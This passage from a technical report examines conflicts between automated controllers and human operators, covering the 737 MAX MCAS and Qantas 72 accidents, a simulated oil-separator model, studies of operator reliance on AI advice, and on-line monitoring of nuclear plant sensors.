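The first officer's corrections lasted 10 seconds in total, while the automatic movements lasted about 24 seconds. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. By 23:31:46 the aircraft was falling at more than 50 metres a second. All 189 people on board died. The stabiliser was still moving in the last fifteen seconds, so the cut-out switches must have been in their normal position.

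Euronews (2019) reported the Indonesian finding that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system. The aircraft also lacked a warning that might have alerted them to the sensor problem. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to appear when readings from the two vanes differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Boeing had meant the message to be standard, but the software showed it only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge, which about a fifth of airlines had. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned a correction for 2020. Even a working message might not have saved the flight, because its checklist gave the crew no actions to take.

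### Ethiopian 302

After the first crash, the FAA concluded from the previous evening's flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the failure and deal with it. The flight was weak evidence for this, because its crew had coped with a third pilot's help and the next crew had failed. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a revised checklist with instructions to use the cut-out switches.

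Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left vane soon read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the crew countered MCAS with the electric trim, then used the cut-out switches and found that trimming by hand did not work. The cut-out had frozen the stabiliser in place, and air loads make the hand wheel harder to turn at high speed. The FAA later revised the checklist to tell crews that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn.

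The recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands but only three stabiliser movements, which is consistent with one command arriving while the power to the electric trim was off. Someone had evidently restored the power by near the end of the flight, because the electric trim was working again, and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more. All 157 people on board died.

Ethiopia's final report gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause, according to the text quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, objects that the report leaves out evidence that a foreign object, most likely a bird, broke off the vane. It also calls the report's criticism of missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators after the first crash. France's investigators,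 BEA (2023), accept the conclusions about MCAS but want a fuller analysis of what the crew did between the loss of the vane and the first MCAS activation. That request is fair, but the design would still have been unacceptable if the crew had handled the first few minutes better.

### What Boeing changed

FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and let it return in November 2020. By then it required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The main changes each answer a particular failure:

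| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate MCAS | The computer compares both vanes and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| MCAS acted again after each pilot correction | One activation per high-angle event; MCAS resets only when the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Repeated movements went beyond what the column could counter | A limit on total movement, which always leaves the pilot enough control through the column alone |
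| Most aircraft never showed the disagreement warning | The warning works on every aircraft |
| Crews did not recognise the failure | Eight new or revised checklists, and compulsory training |
| A repair left the sensor miscalibrated | An independent final check after repair, and a test of both sensors before the aircraft returned to service |

The vanes differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the new comparison would have disabled MCAS on both. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the safest response here is to disable MCAS. Requiring both sensors to agree weakened the backup at Taum Sauk, where failing to act meant a flood, but losing MCAS does much less harm. The FAA's review found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with MCAS on or off.

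Smaller errors pass the 5.5-degree test, so the software also takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. If one vane holds steady at 4 degrees while the other swings between 1 and 7, and the previous result was 4, the result stays at 4.

If the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS skips the comparison and uses the other sensor alone. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false activation could then move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees.

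Pressing the trim switch now pauses MCAS without resetting it. Afterwards, MCAS can complete only what remains of its original movement. Under the overall limit, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser moves too far from its position when MCAS first activated. The FAA does not expect this limit ever to be reached, because the other changes should prevent repeated activations. Boeing describes the limit as a maximum that the pilot can override with the control column.

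### Qantas 72: three sensors and a filter

Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, had an accident on 7 October 2008 while flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, attributes the accident to a rare fault in one of the aircraft's three independent flight-data units and a gap in the flight computers' software. The other two units worked correctly throughout, so using more sensors would not by itself have prevented the accident.

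On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down. At 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending spikes, which are momentary wrong values. Many probably arose when the unit attached one quantity's label to another's value. The unit marked the false angles of attack as valid. In the two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, at least 22 caution chimes and 10 stall warnings sounded, but none indicated what was about to happen.

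The computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second. If one unit's reading differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, but the spikes were too short to trigger this.

For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values, which would have excluded unit 1's spikes. According to the ATSB, Airbus treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle value wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how quickly it could change.

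A separate filter dealt with spikes. When sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. It then took one new average without comparing the sensors or limiting the change, and went back to normal. The filter worked as long as sensor 1 was reading correctly at the moment the 1.2 seconds ran out. ATSB's reconstruction of the first dive shows what happened when it wasn't:

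| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used by the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Less than 1 s | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the new average |
| About 1.6 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The limit on rapid change, meant as a protection, prolonged the error by making the value fall slowly. The flight recorder sampled the angle of attack only once a second, so the exact timing comes from a simulation, which closely reproduces the recorded elevator movement. That movement consisted of 4 degrees from the stall protection and 6 degrees from a second function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed.

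The aircraft pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost about 200 metres. The captain pulled back on the sidestick almost at once, but it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. Explaining the second dive requires at least four spikes in succession.

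At least 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and the first dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

Airbus first issued a procedure for dealing with a faulty unit, then redesigned the software so that the same pattern of spikes could not cause another dive. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, changed the unit's self-tests to make them more likely to catch the fault. Reviews, safety analyses and simulations in 1991 and 1992 had not revealed the flaw in the filter. The ATSB knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours, so it is hard to blame the developers for testing too little. A more useful test would have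 fed the filter repeated spikes at every possible spacing.

### Matching authority to evidence

A controller's authority is how far it can move the equipment. The original MCAS had a modest limit on each movement but no limit on the total, and it relied on a single sensor. The A330's computers normally used much better data, but for one sample after each 1.2-second hold they relied on an unchecked average while keeping their full authority.

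The redesigned MCAS has no authority when its sensors disagree, and it cannot exceed the overall limit even when they agree. The A330 already had a similar rule near the ground. Below 500 feet, its stall protection acted only if a high angle-of-attack reading lasted two seconds. The computers would have rejected the faulty unit before a false reading lasted that long, so these spikes could not have activated the protection just before landing.

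Under the same approach, a plant controller could make small valve movements based on one level reading but would need a second, independent measurement before opening the valve fully. However, it would respond more slowly to real changes whenever one sensor was out of service.

### Overrides that last

The captain of Lion Air 610 successfully overrode MCAS 21 times, but he had to do it again every quarter of a minute. This depended on his habit of trimming all the way back, which the first officer did not do after taking the controls. An override that lasted until a person cancelled it would not have depended on this habit. The cut-out switches provided a lasting override, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, which the crew of Ethiopian 302 needed to undo what MCAS had already done. A better switch would have stopped the automatic commands and let the pilots keep using the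 motor. Switching a tank's control loop to manual works this way, since the operator can still move the valve.

A lasting override can also fail if the next crew doesn't know about it. The evening crew on the Lion Air aircraft had stopped MCAS with the cutout switches, but the switches were returned to normal and no one recorded their use in the log, so the next crew started with MCAS active and no warning of the problem.

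In *Averting dangers of automated controls*, Lieberman compares the two aircraft cases with refineries, drawing on long experience of running them. In 1975 a chemical deposit at a Texas City refinery blocked a distillation tower's pressure sensor and relief valve. The controller was heating the tower to maintain pressure, and the high-pressure alarm used the same blocked connection. Lieberman noticed a local gauge reading 450 pounds per square inch, above the tower's design pressure of 360, switched the heating to manual, and moved the alarm to another connection. Lieberman now switches to manual whenever an instrument contradicts what is visible in the plant.

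That advice is sound, but it only works if the person believes the right evidence. During a start-up in 1980, a colleague warned Lieberman that parts of a furnace were glowing near their temperature limit. Lieberman trusted a badly installed thermometer instead and asked for more gas. The damage shut the unit down for two weeks.

### The case for limiting the pilot

These two cases don't show that people should always be able to overrule the computer. Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle even if the pilot commands more. A frightened or disoriented pilot may pull back during a stall and make it worse. The A330's protection exists to prevent this, and it couldn't if pilots could always override it by pulling hard enough. Nobody can count the stalls it has prevented, because they leave no accident to investigate, but if there have been even a few,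 they outweigh the one known false dive of this kind in 28 million flight hours.

This argument is weak when applied to the original MCAS, which was meant to give the control column the required feel. It is much stronger for the A330, because letting the pilot overrule the computer would hardly have helped on Qantas 72. The captain pulled back about a second after the dive began, but the elevators reached their furthest nose-down position within that same second, so only a better check on the reading could have acted in time.

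## When an operator and a controller disagree: a simulated oil separator and tests with people

The crew of Lion Air 610 and the MCAS software moved the same stabiliser in opposite directions for more than five minutes. An operator and a controller can do the same with a valve. Wen simulated the 1 m tank, with its setpoint of 0.50 m, to study such disagreements, and published the model with five colleagues in 2022. The model defines disagreement precisely, but its simulated operator never makes a mistake. Experiments with pilots, marine engineers and chemical engineering students give a better idea of how real people cope.

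### Measuring a disagreement

Wen measures two differences. The observation difference is the controller's reading minus the operator's, and the action difference is the controller's command minus the operator's:

d_x = x_C − x_H

d_u = u_C − u_H

If the controller's sensor reads 0.54 m while the operator's gauge shows 0.50 m, the observation difference is 0.04 m. If the controller then outputs a valve opening of 30% and the operator chooses 60%, the action difference is −30 percentage points.

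Both differences need a limit, because two working instruments never give exactly the same reading. Wen assumes that normal readings follow a bell curve around 0.50 m with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.01 m. A reading more than 3σ from the setpoint (below 0.47 m or above 0.53 m) counts as a fault. An observation conflict occurs when the two readings differ by more than 1σ, or 1 cm. For actions, the limit is σ multiplied by how strongly the valve command responds to the level near the setpoint. If a 1 cm change in level normally moves the valve by 2 percentage points, commands more than 2 points apart are in conflict.

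A conflict diverges while the difference is moving away from zero and converges while it is moving back toward zero. Above the upper limit, for example, a positive rate of change means the conflict is getting worse. Wen counts a conflict as resolved when a person's intervention changes it from diverging to converging. The raw difference is noisy, so Wen smooths it or fits straight lines to it before calculating the rate of change.

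An action conflict also requires both readings to lie outside the 3σ band, which confirms that something is wrong. The controller must have at least as much power over the valve as the operator does, because an operator with priority could end the dispute by switching the loop to manual.

That last condition is the most useful part of the model because it is a design choice. A plant can rule out action conflicts by always giving manual control priority. The observation conflict remains, though, and manual priority does harm if the operator trusts the wrong instrument, as Lieberman did with the furnace thermometer in 1980.

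### Three faults on one separator

The tank represents a two-phase separator, a vessel in which oil collects below gas. A transmitter calculates the oil level from a pressure difference and sends it to the controller. The operator reads a separate gauge, a tube on the side of the vessel. The operator and the controller can adjust the valve at the same time. Wen ran the simulation for 3,000 seconds and introduced three faults in the transmitter.

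The first fault began at 500 s, when the transmitter's reading started to rise by about 3 cm a minute. At 600 s it set off an alarm, but the operator's gauge still showed a normal level. The operator suspected that sand from the crude oil had fouled the transmitter, and flushed it at 800 s. The reading was back to normal by 900 s. Nobody had touched the valve, so this was only an observation conflict. Wen's controller also left the valve alone, which is a generous assumption because an ordinary controller would have started closing it as soon as the reading rose.

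At 1200 s the reading began to fall. The gauge also showed the level falling, but by a clearly different amount. From 1300 s the controller opened the valve while the operator tried to stop it from opening too far. At 1600 s the operator found that the transmitter was giving wrong numbers and reset it, and the level recovered within 100 s.

In the third dispute, the reading started to rise at 2000 s and set off the alarm at 2060 s, while the operator's gauge showed the level falling. The controller kept closing the valve and the operator kept opening it for more than seven minutes, until the valve broke at 2500 s and went fully open. The reading was then 0.72 m and differed from the gauge by 0.30 m, so the gauge must have shown about 0.42 m. The tank overflowed 20 seconds after the valve broke.

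The overflow is a limited finding. Wen's equations describe the tank and the two controllers but not valve wear, so Wen appears to have put the break at 2500 s into the scenario. The simulated plant also has no separate high-level trip with its own shut-off valve, which could have stopped the flow. The third case does show how a dispute can last, since neither side had the authority to end it and this time the operator's checks had not found the fault.

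Comparing the two instruments would have given a warning half a minute before the controller's alarm, because the difference between their readings passed the 1σ limit at 2030 s. But on Wen's assumptions, two healthy instruments differ by more than 1σ about 32% of the time, so this limit would cause frequent false conflicts. Wen acknowledges that it "may be relatively strict". A 3σ limit would reduce false conflicts to about 0.3% of the time, and the third fault would still have crossed it before 2060 s.

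### What the risk score measures

Wen turns the size of a disagreement into a risk score. The first step is a "conflict probability", P. For a positive difference d above the limit,

P = [F(d) − F(σ)] / [1 − F(σ)]

where F(d) is the share of healthy differences smaller than d. For a difference of 0.02 m, or 2σ, the bell curve gives F(d) = 0.977 and F(σ) = 0.841. P is therefore 0.136/0.159, or 0.86. Wen takes the severity, S, from a standard statistical curve (an inverse beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10), which simplifies to

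S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

This gives 0.18. The risk is P × S, or 0.15. Wen's own results for 2030 s list a difference of 0.02 m with a lower risk of 0.09, probably because the unrounded difference was nearer 1.7 cm. The formulas give these scores for other differences:

| Difference | "Probability" | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cm | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 3 cm | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
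| 4 cm | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 cm | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The 0.86 measures how unusual the disagreement is. If two healthy instruments happened to differ by more than 1 cm in this direction, the difference would be smaller than 2 cm in 86% of cases. The 0.86 is not the probability of a conflict. Estimating that would require a count of conflicts over many hours of operation, which Wen doesn't have.

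The severity has even less to do with the plant, because it depends only on P, through a curve that Wen assumed. Changing the curve's second parameter from 10 to 1 would make the severity equal to P and raise the risk for the same 2 cm error from 0.15 to 0.73. The score does not depend on how full the tank is, although a 2 cm error matters much more just below the rim than at half full.

At 2080 s, when Wen's score had already reached 0.77, the oil was at about 0.51 m and would not overflow for another 440 seconds. Switching to manual takes a few seconds, yet Wen concludes that people would not have enough time to respond. The score is a reasonably good warning that the readings from two instruments no longer match, but it is a poor estimate of how much danger the plant is in.

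One of the derivations also conflicts with the simulation. Wen argues that the equation linking valve movements to the tank level also links the action difference to the observation difference. But in the first fault, sand rather than the valve caused the observation difference, and there was no action difference.

Wen's biggest simplification is to model the operator as a proportional controller, which moves the valve in proportion to the gap between the setpoint and the gauge reading. The model doesn't include an operator misreading the gauge, looking at another screen or suspecting that the gauge is wrong. Wen leaves out human error because it is hard to predict and quantify.

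### Automation surprise

Aviation researchers call it an "automation surprise" when an automatic system does something its operator did not expect. Often neither side has malfunctioned. *What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes "knowledge conflicts", in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal with different information. Two pilots who both want to reach 5,000 feet will act against each other if one believes the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other at 4,000. Wen's disputes about the oil level are also knowledge conflicts.

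One of their real cases involved Ressac, an unmanned helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. In July 2011 it was flying automatically towards the first of three waypoints when rain began. The safety pilot took over with a switch that cut off the automation but sent no signal to the flight software. While bringing the helicopter in to land, the pilot happened to fly over the first waypoint, and the software recorded that leg as finished. When the rain stopped, the pilot handed control back, and Ressac set off for the second waypoint, although everyone on the ground expected it to head for the first. Nobody on the team could explain why, and people began to panic.

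The override had worked, and the problem began only when control was handed back. The same can happen with a tank. If its controller keeps adding up the error while the loop is in manual, it may move the valve sharply as soon as the operator returns it to automatic. Industrial controllers usually avoid this by tracking the operator's valve position during manual control.

In an earlier case, a pilot's own action caused the surprise. The crew of an MD-88 airliner had set a target altitude, and the autopilot had begun to level off as the aircraft approached it. A pilot then selected a different climb mode, which cancelled the levelling off. The autopilot had already disarmed the function that would have restarted the levelling off, so the aircraft climbed through the target.

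To find such traps before anyone flies, the researchers use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one state to another as events occur. One token tracks the autopilot's actual mode, and another tracks the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in. If the autopilot changes mode without the pilot noticing, the tokens end up in different places, and any later step that requires them together is blocked. An analyst can search the diagram for these blocked steps.

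*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) tested the method on people. The researchers designed an autopilot, found three blocked steps in its diagram and staged all three in a flight simulator. Ten light-aircraft pilots, with 55 to 12,000 hours of flying experience, took part. The researchers told them the purpose of the experiment and taught them the autopilot's logic. During an hour of simulator practice, the pilots met each of the three situations, explained it and recovered from it. They then flew a 15-minute test.

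In the first situation, air traffic control told the pilots to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above them. Their aircraft was close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot made it climb to slow down. In the second, a sudden increase in speed near 11,000 feet disconnected the autopilot just before it would have levelled off, and the overspeed alarm suppressed the usual disconnection sound. In the third, the pilots had ordered a descent, but two protective rules together made the aircraft fly level.

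| Staged conflict | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs when it should fly level | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnects before levelling off | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Flies level when it should descend | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The pilots noticed 20 of the 28 conflicts and solved nine. In the first situation, they were busy entering new instructions, and most missed the climb. They did better in the second because they were already watching the altimeter as they approached the target. Even there, the first useful action came 3 to 37 seconds after the disconnection. Two of the three pilots who failed had reacted within nine seconds, so reacting quickly was not enough.

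The third situation is the most informative for plant operators. Eight of nine pilots could see that the aircraft wasn't descending, but only one said afterwards that they had understood why. The others thought the autopilot had broken. An alarm that compared the actual level with the target would have gone off here, but nobody would have known from it what to do.

The study was small, and every pilot faced the conflicts in the same order. Airline pilots have more experience with automation and might have done better. But these pilots expected trouble and had practised the same three problems that day, which are advantages most control-room operators would not have.

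### What a takeover asks of a crew

Wen's operator also works alone, with one valve to watch. On a ship, taking over from a failed controller can need several people. Tusher, Nazir and colleagues interviewed seven marine engineers about such failures for *Exploring the effects of automation malfunction on team communication and coordination*. One described posting an extra person at a valve that normally moved by itself. The officer on watch had to call or signal that person for every change in position. Several engineers reported more communication during manual operation, and some worried about using walkie-talkies in a noisy engine room.

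The researchers then asked 32 engineers to imagine that an automatic valve in the engine's cooling-water system had failed. The engineers rated how much coordination each of 13 tasks would need, in normal operation and after the failure. The average teamwork requirement rose from 37.35% to 42.49%. Thirteen engineers rated it higher after the failure, 19 rated it the same and none rated it lower. Among the engineers who rated it higher, the average increase was therefore almost 13 percentage points.

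These are opinions about a hypothetical fault, and nobody measured what a crew did. The interviews are more useful than the percentages because engineers described practical obstacles in them. One engineer's company usually had no separate checklist for automation failures, and another engineer had an emergency checklist but no time to read it. A plant that relies on manual control for protection needs enough people on shift to take over, including at night, when many engine rooms run with the engineer only on call.

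### Advice from an AI in a chemical control room

The experiment closest to an AI-assisted plant used a simulated formaldehyde factory. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 87 of its 92 participants, who were mostly chemical engineering students. The study divided participants into four groups. The first had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. The second also had alarms sorted by importance, and the third had sorted alarms and procedures on screen. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed a few steps to take.

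Each participant dealt with three failures. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the third, a temperature controller failed and alarms flooded the screen. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field crew could repair the cooling.

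Participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster in the first two situations than those with only on-screen procedures. They also had fewer alarms to deal with. But the AI did not significantly reduce the error rate in any of the three situations. During the alarm flood, when operators most needed help, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

Sorting the alarms did seem to help during the flood. The group with sorted alarms made fewer errors than the group without them, but set the cooling less accurately. The evidence for fewer errors is modest (p = 0.034, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred). The researchers ran 31 tests on that pair of groups, so one or two results this strong could easily be due to chance.

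In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report observations that explain some of the numbers. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and many preferred the ordinary procedures. Some tried to follow both the procedures and the AI, decided that the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Others used it only when they had no time to read the full procedure.

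During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue. An override button has to be easy to find but hard to press by accident.

### Relying on wrong advice

Amazu and colleagues did not deliberately make the AI's advice wrong, so their experiment cannot show whether operators would catch a mistake. This matters because an AI that receives a false level reading may give confident advice based on it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as trusting an AI's advice when one would have decided better alone. By that definition, a person can consistently follow an AI's advice without over-relying on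 it, provided that the AI makes better decisions than the person would alone.

The clearest measurements of over-reliance come from medicine. *AISIM* studied general practitioners and radiologists who used an AI tool to interpret medical images. When the tool's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that a user's answer matched one of them were about 3.8 times as high as without the tool. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 8.8. If one in ten unaided answers would have matched a wrong suggestion, an increase of 3.8 times in the odds would raise that to about three in ten. Specialist radiologists did not clearly resist the errors better than general practitioners, although the study could have missed a moderate difference.

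Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes similar results in a hospital scenario, where inaccurate AI predictions were associated with bad decisions. Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025) reports that the participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Unlike a nurse reading a case file, a plant operator can watch how the process responds to each action. That feedback should expose some bad advice, but not much if it comes through the same faulty sensor that misled the AI.

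People also misjudge situations when no AI is involved. In *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, Andersen (2018) found confirmation bias among operators, a tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Some also made errors because they applied habits from their own plant that didn't fit the simulated one. The design of the procedures made this worse. An operator who disagrees with a controller may therefore be wrong, a possibility that none of Wen's three faults covers.

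Over a longer period, reliance may also erode operators' manual skill. Operators who rarely move the valves by hand get little practice, and then have to do it when the plant is behaving abnormally. Tusher and colleagues list skill deterioration among the known problems of automation, citing research that goes back to 1983. Their own interviews did not measure it, and there was no consensus among the interviewees that engineers perform worse after long periods of monitoring. The simulator experiments cannot show whether manual skill declines over time, because all the participants had trained only hours earlier. Testing this would require following operators for months and comparing those who regularly practise manual control with those who don't.

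### Training, explanations and alarms

The pilot study is the strongest evidence against depending on training. Participants who had rehearsed the exact failures the same day still did not solve 19 of 28 conflicts. Researchers at Ohio State University reached a similar conclusion about hospitals, where a good AI and a brief introduction were not enough to keep people safe. They recommend testing the staff and the algorithm together, with the algorithm performing well, moderately and badly.

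Even so, some simple instructions help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of a simulated AI that always gave the wrong answer for one type of sample. Those who first read a short warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes adopted fewer of the AI's errors. One warning might not still work after a year in which the AI was almost always right, so plants have reason to repeat the lesson with simulator drills that give operators wrong advice and check who catches it.

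Another option is to ask people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who did this were less likely to follow misleading advice. In a control room, the operator could record the level on the independent gauge and a diagnosis before the AI's suggestion appears. This would suit a setpoint change that can wait ten minutes, but it would not have suited the alarm flood in the formaldehyde plant.

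Explanations could make advice easier to check if they point to something the operator can verify. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tested this with chest X-rays and AI recommendations that were wrong in 6 of 24 cases. Explanations that users could check against the image led them to examine the relevant evidence more. Examining the evidence doesn't guarantee the right decision, but most of the pilots failed to do even that in their first conflict. For the third conflict, Pizziol and colleagues suggest a message saying that the aircraft is flying level because its speed is too high and the programmed descent is inconsistent with that. A plant's equivalent might read "closing inlet because transmitter shows 0.72 m", displayed beside the 0.42 m from the other gauge.

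More text on the screen can also cause problems. The formaldehyde experiment showed that two sets of instructions could confuse people even when both were correct. Pizziol and colleagues also point out that people may miss or misread any message, however well designed. Where possible, they would rather change the automation so that it doesn't switch modes without the pilot's agreement. That isn't always possible, because no autopilot can keep flying an aircraft outside its safe limits.

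The control-room experiment supports better alarms most directly, although the statistics are weak. Sorting alarms by importance is fairly safe because all of them remain available. Having an AI hide the less important ones is riskier. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an invented hospital ward where an AI labels a patient "low risk" after missing a heart rate that has been rising slowly for hours. A drifting level sensor produces a similarly slow change, and an operator who sees no alarm has little reason to read the gauge.

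Plants might also detect when the operator is overloaded. Amazu and colleagues propose predicting mistakes from records the control system already keeps, such as response times and the number of alarms a person acknowledges, without the need for eye trackers or electrodes. Using such predictions to change the work in real time is much further off. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a review of 39 papers on manufacturing, found no validated system that combined live measurements of workers' condition, automatic changes to their workload and feedback from the workers. The review did not cover companies' unpublished systems.

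## Nuclear plants: checking each sensor against the others

An oil separator may have only two level gauges to compare, but a nuclear plant has hundreds of instruments, and many of their readings rise and fall together with the reactor's power. Software can therefore estimate what each sensor should read by using the other sensors' readings while the plant runs. Engineers call this on-line monitoring. It is meant to tell staff which sensors need calibration, and it does not move valves or trip equipment.

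### Why reactors recalibrate on a schedule

Engineers set a reactor's trip points short of the safety limits to allow for measurement errors. If the reactor must shut down by 110% of full power and the instruments could be wrong by 2 percentage points, the trip point can be no higher than 108%. Part of that margin is to allow for drift since the last calibration, so someone has to check that the sensor has not drifted beyond this allowance.

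US plants traditionally check the calibration of their sensors at every refuelling outage. Technicians isolate each sensor, sometimes by removing it, and feed it a series of known inputs, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*. A sensor that goes wrong soon after an outage can give false readings until the next outage.

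Most of the instruments that nuclear plants calibrate don't need correction. The fullest account is *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a three-volume study that University of Tennessee researchers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 instrument channels that a plant calibrated needed correction. Each calibration cost $900 to $2,000, so a plant with 100 channels would spend $90,000 to $200,000 per outage, nearly all of it on instruments that were already accurate. Calibration also exposes workers to radiation, and they may leave a good sensor badly adjusted.

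### Averaging sensors that measure the same thing

The simplest form of on-line monitoring compares several sensors that measure the same quantity. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, developed a program that averages the readings, weighting each sensor by the number of others it agrees with. Suppose three sensors read 95.0, 95.2 and 98.0, and the program treats readings within 1.0 of each other as agreeing. The first two sensors agree with each other, and the third agrees with neither, so it gets no weight. The estimate is therefore 95.1, and the third sensor reads 2.9 too high. The V.C. Summer and Catawba plants used this program, and the French utility EDF reported that a similar one detected drift early and saved money.

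Averaging the sensors' readings cannot reveal a drift that all the sensors share, which is a common-cause failure. At Millstone 3, in Connecticut, oil gradually leaked out of a group of pressure transmitters in 1987, and their readings all drifted in the same direction. The NRC study identifies no other such case. Comparing the pressure readings with temperatures and flows could have exposed the drift, but that requires a model of how these quantities normally vary together.

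### Predicting each reading from stored states

Auto-associative kernel regression builds such a model from the plant's records, without equations for the reactor. "Auto-associative" means that the model predicts the readings of the same sensors that supply its inputs. The second volume of the NRC study describes the method.

Engineers first store sets of readings from times when the plant and its sensors were healthy. When a new set arrives, the software measures its distance d from each stored state. This is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences, sensor by sensor. Each stored state then gets the weight

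w = exp(−d²/2h²)

where h, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weighted average of the stored states gives an expected value for every sensor, and the reading minus the expected value is the residual.

Take three sensors, for feedwater flow, steam flow and turbine pressure, each expressed as a percentage of its full-power value. The plant is running at 95%, but the feedwater sensor has drifted up by 3 points, so the readings are 98, 95 and 95. With h = 3, three stored states give these weights:

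| Stored state | Distance from 98, 95, 95 | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90 | 10.7 | 0.002 | 0.27% |
| 95, 95, 95 | 3.0 | 0.607 | 92.16% |
| 100, 100, 100 | 7.3 | 0.050 | 7.57% |

The weighted average is 95.36 for each sensor. The feedwater sensor's residual is 98 − 95.36 = 2.64, slightly less than the true drift of 3. The other two sensors are healthy, but each has a residual of −0.36. The false reading made the plant appear closer to the 100% state than it was, which raised all three expected values, an effect engineers call spillover.

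In this example, 12% of the drift (0.36 out of 3) leaked into the expected values, which hid part of the fault. If 20% of a drift leaks and the model can only detect residuals above 1%, the sensor must drift by 1%/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25%, before anyone can be confident that something is wrong.

A narrower bandwidth reduces spillover, but it makes the model worse at handling conditions that fall between the stored states. The last column of this table shows the false residual on every sensor when nothing is wrong and the plant is running at 97%:

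| Bandwidth h | Residual on the drifted sensor | Residual on each healthy sensor | False residual with the plant healthy at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.98 | −0.02 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 2.64 | −0.36 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 2.07 | −0.93 | 0.14 |

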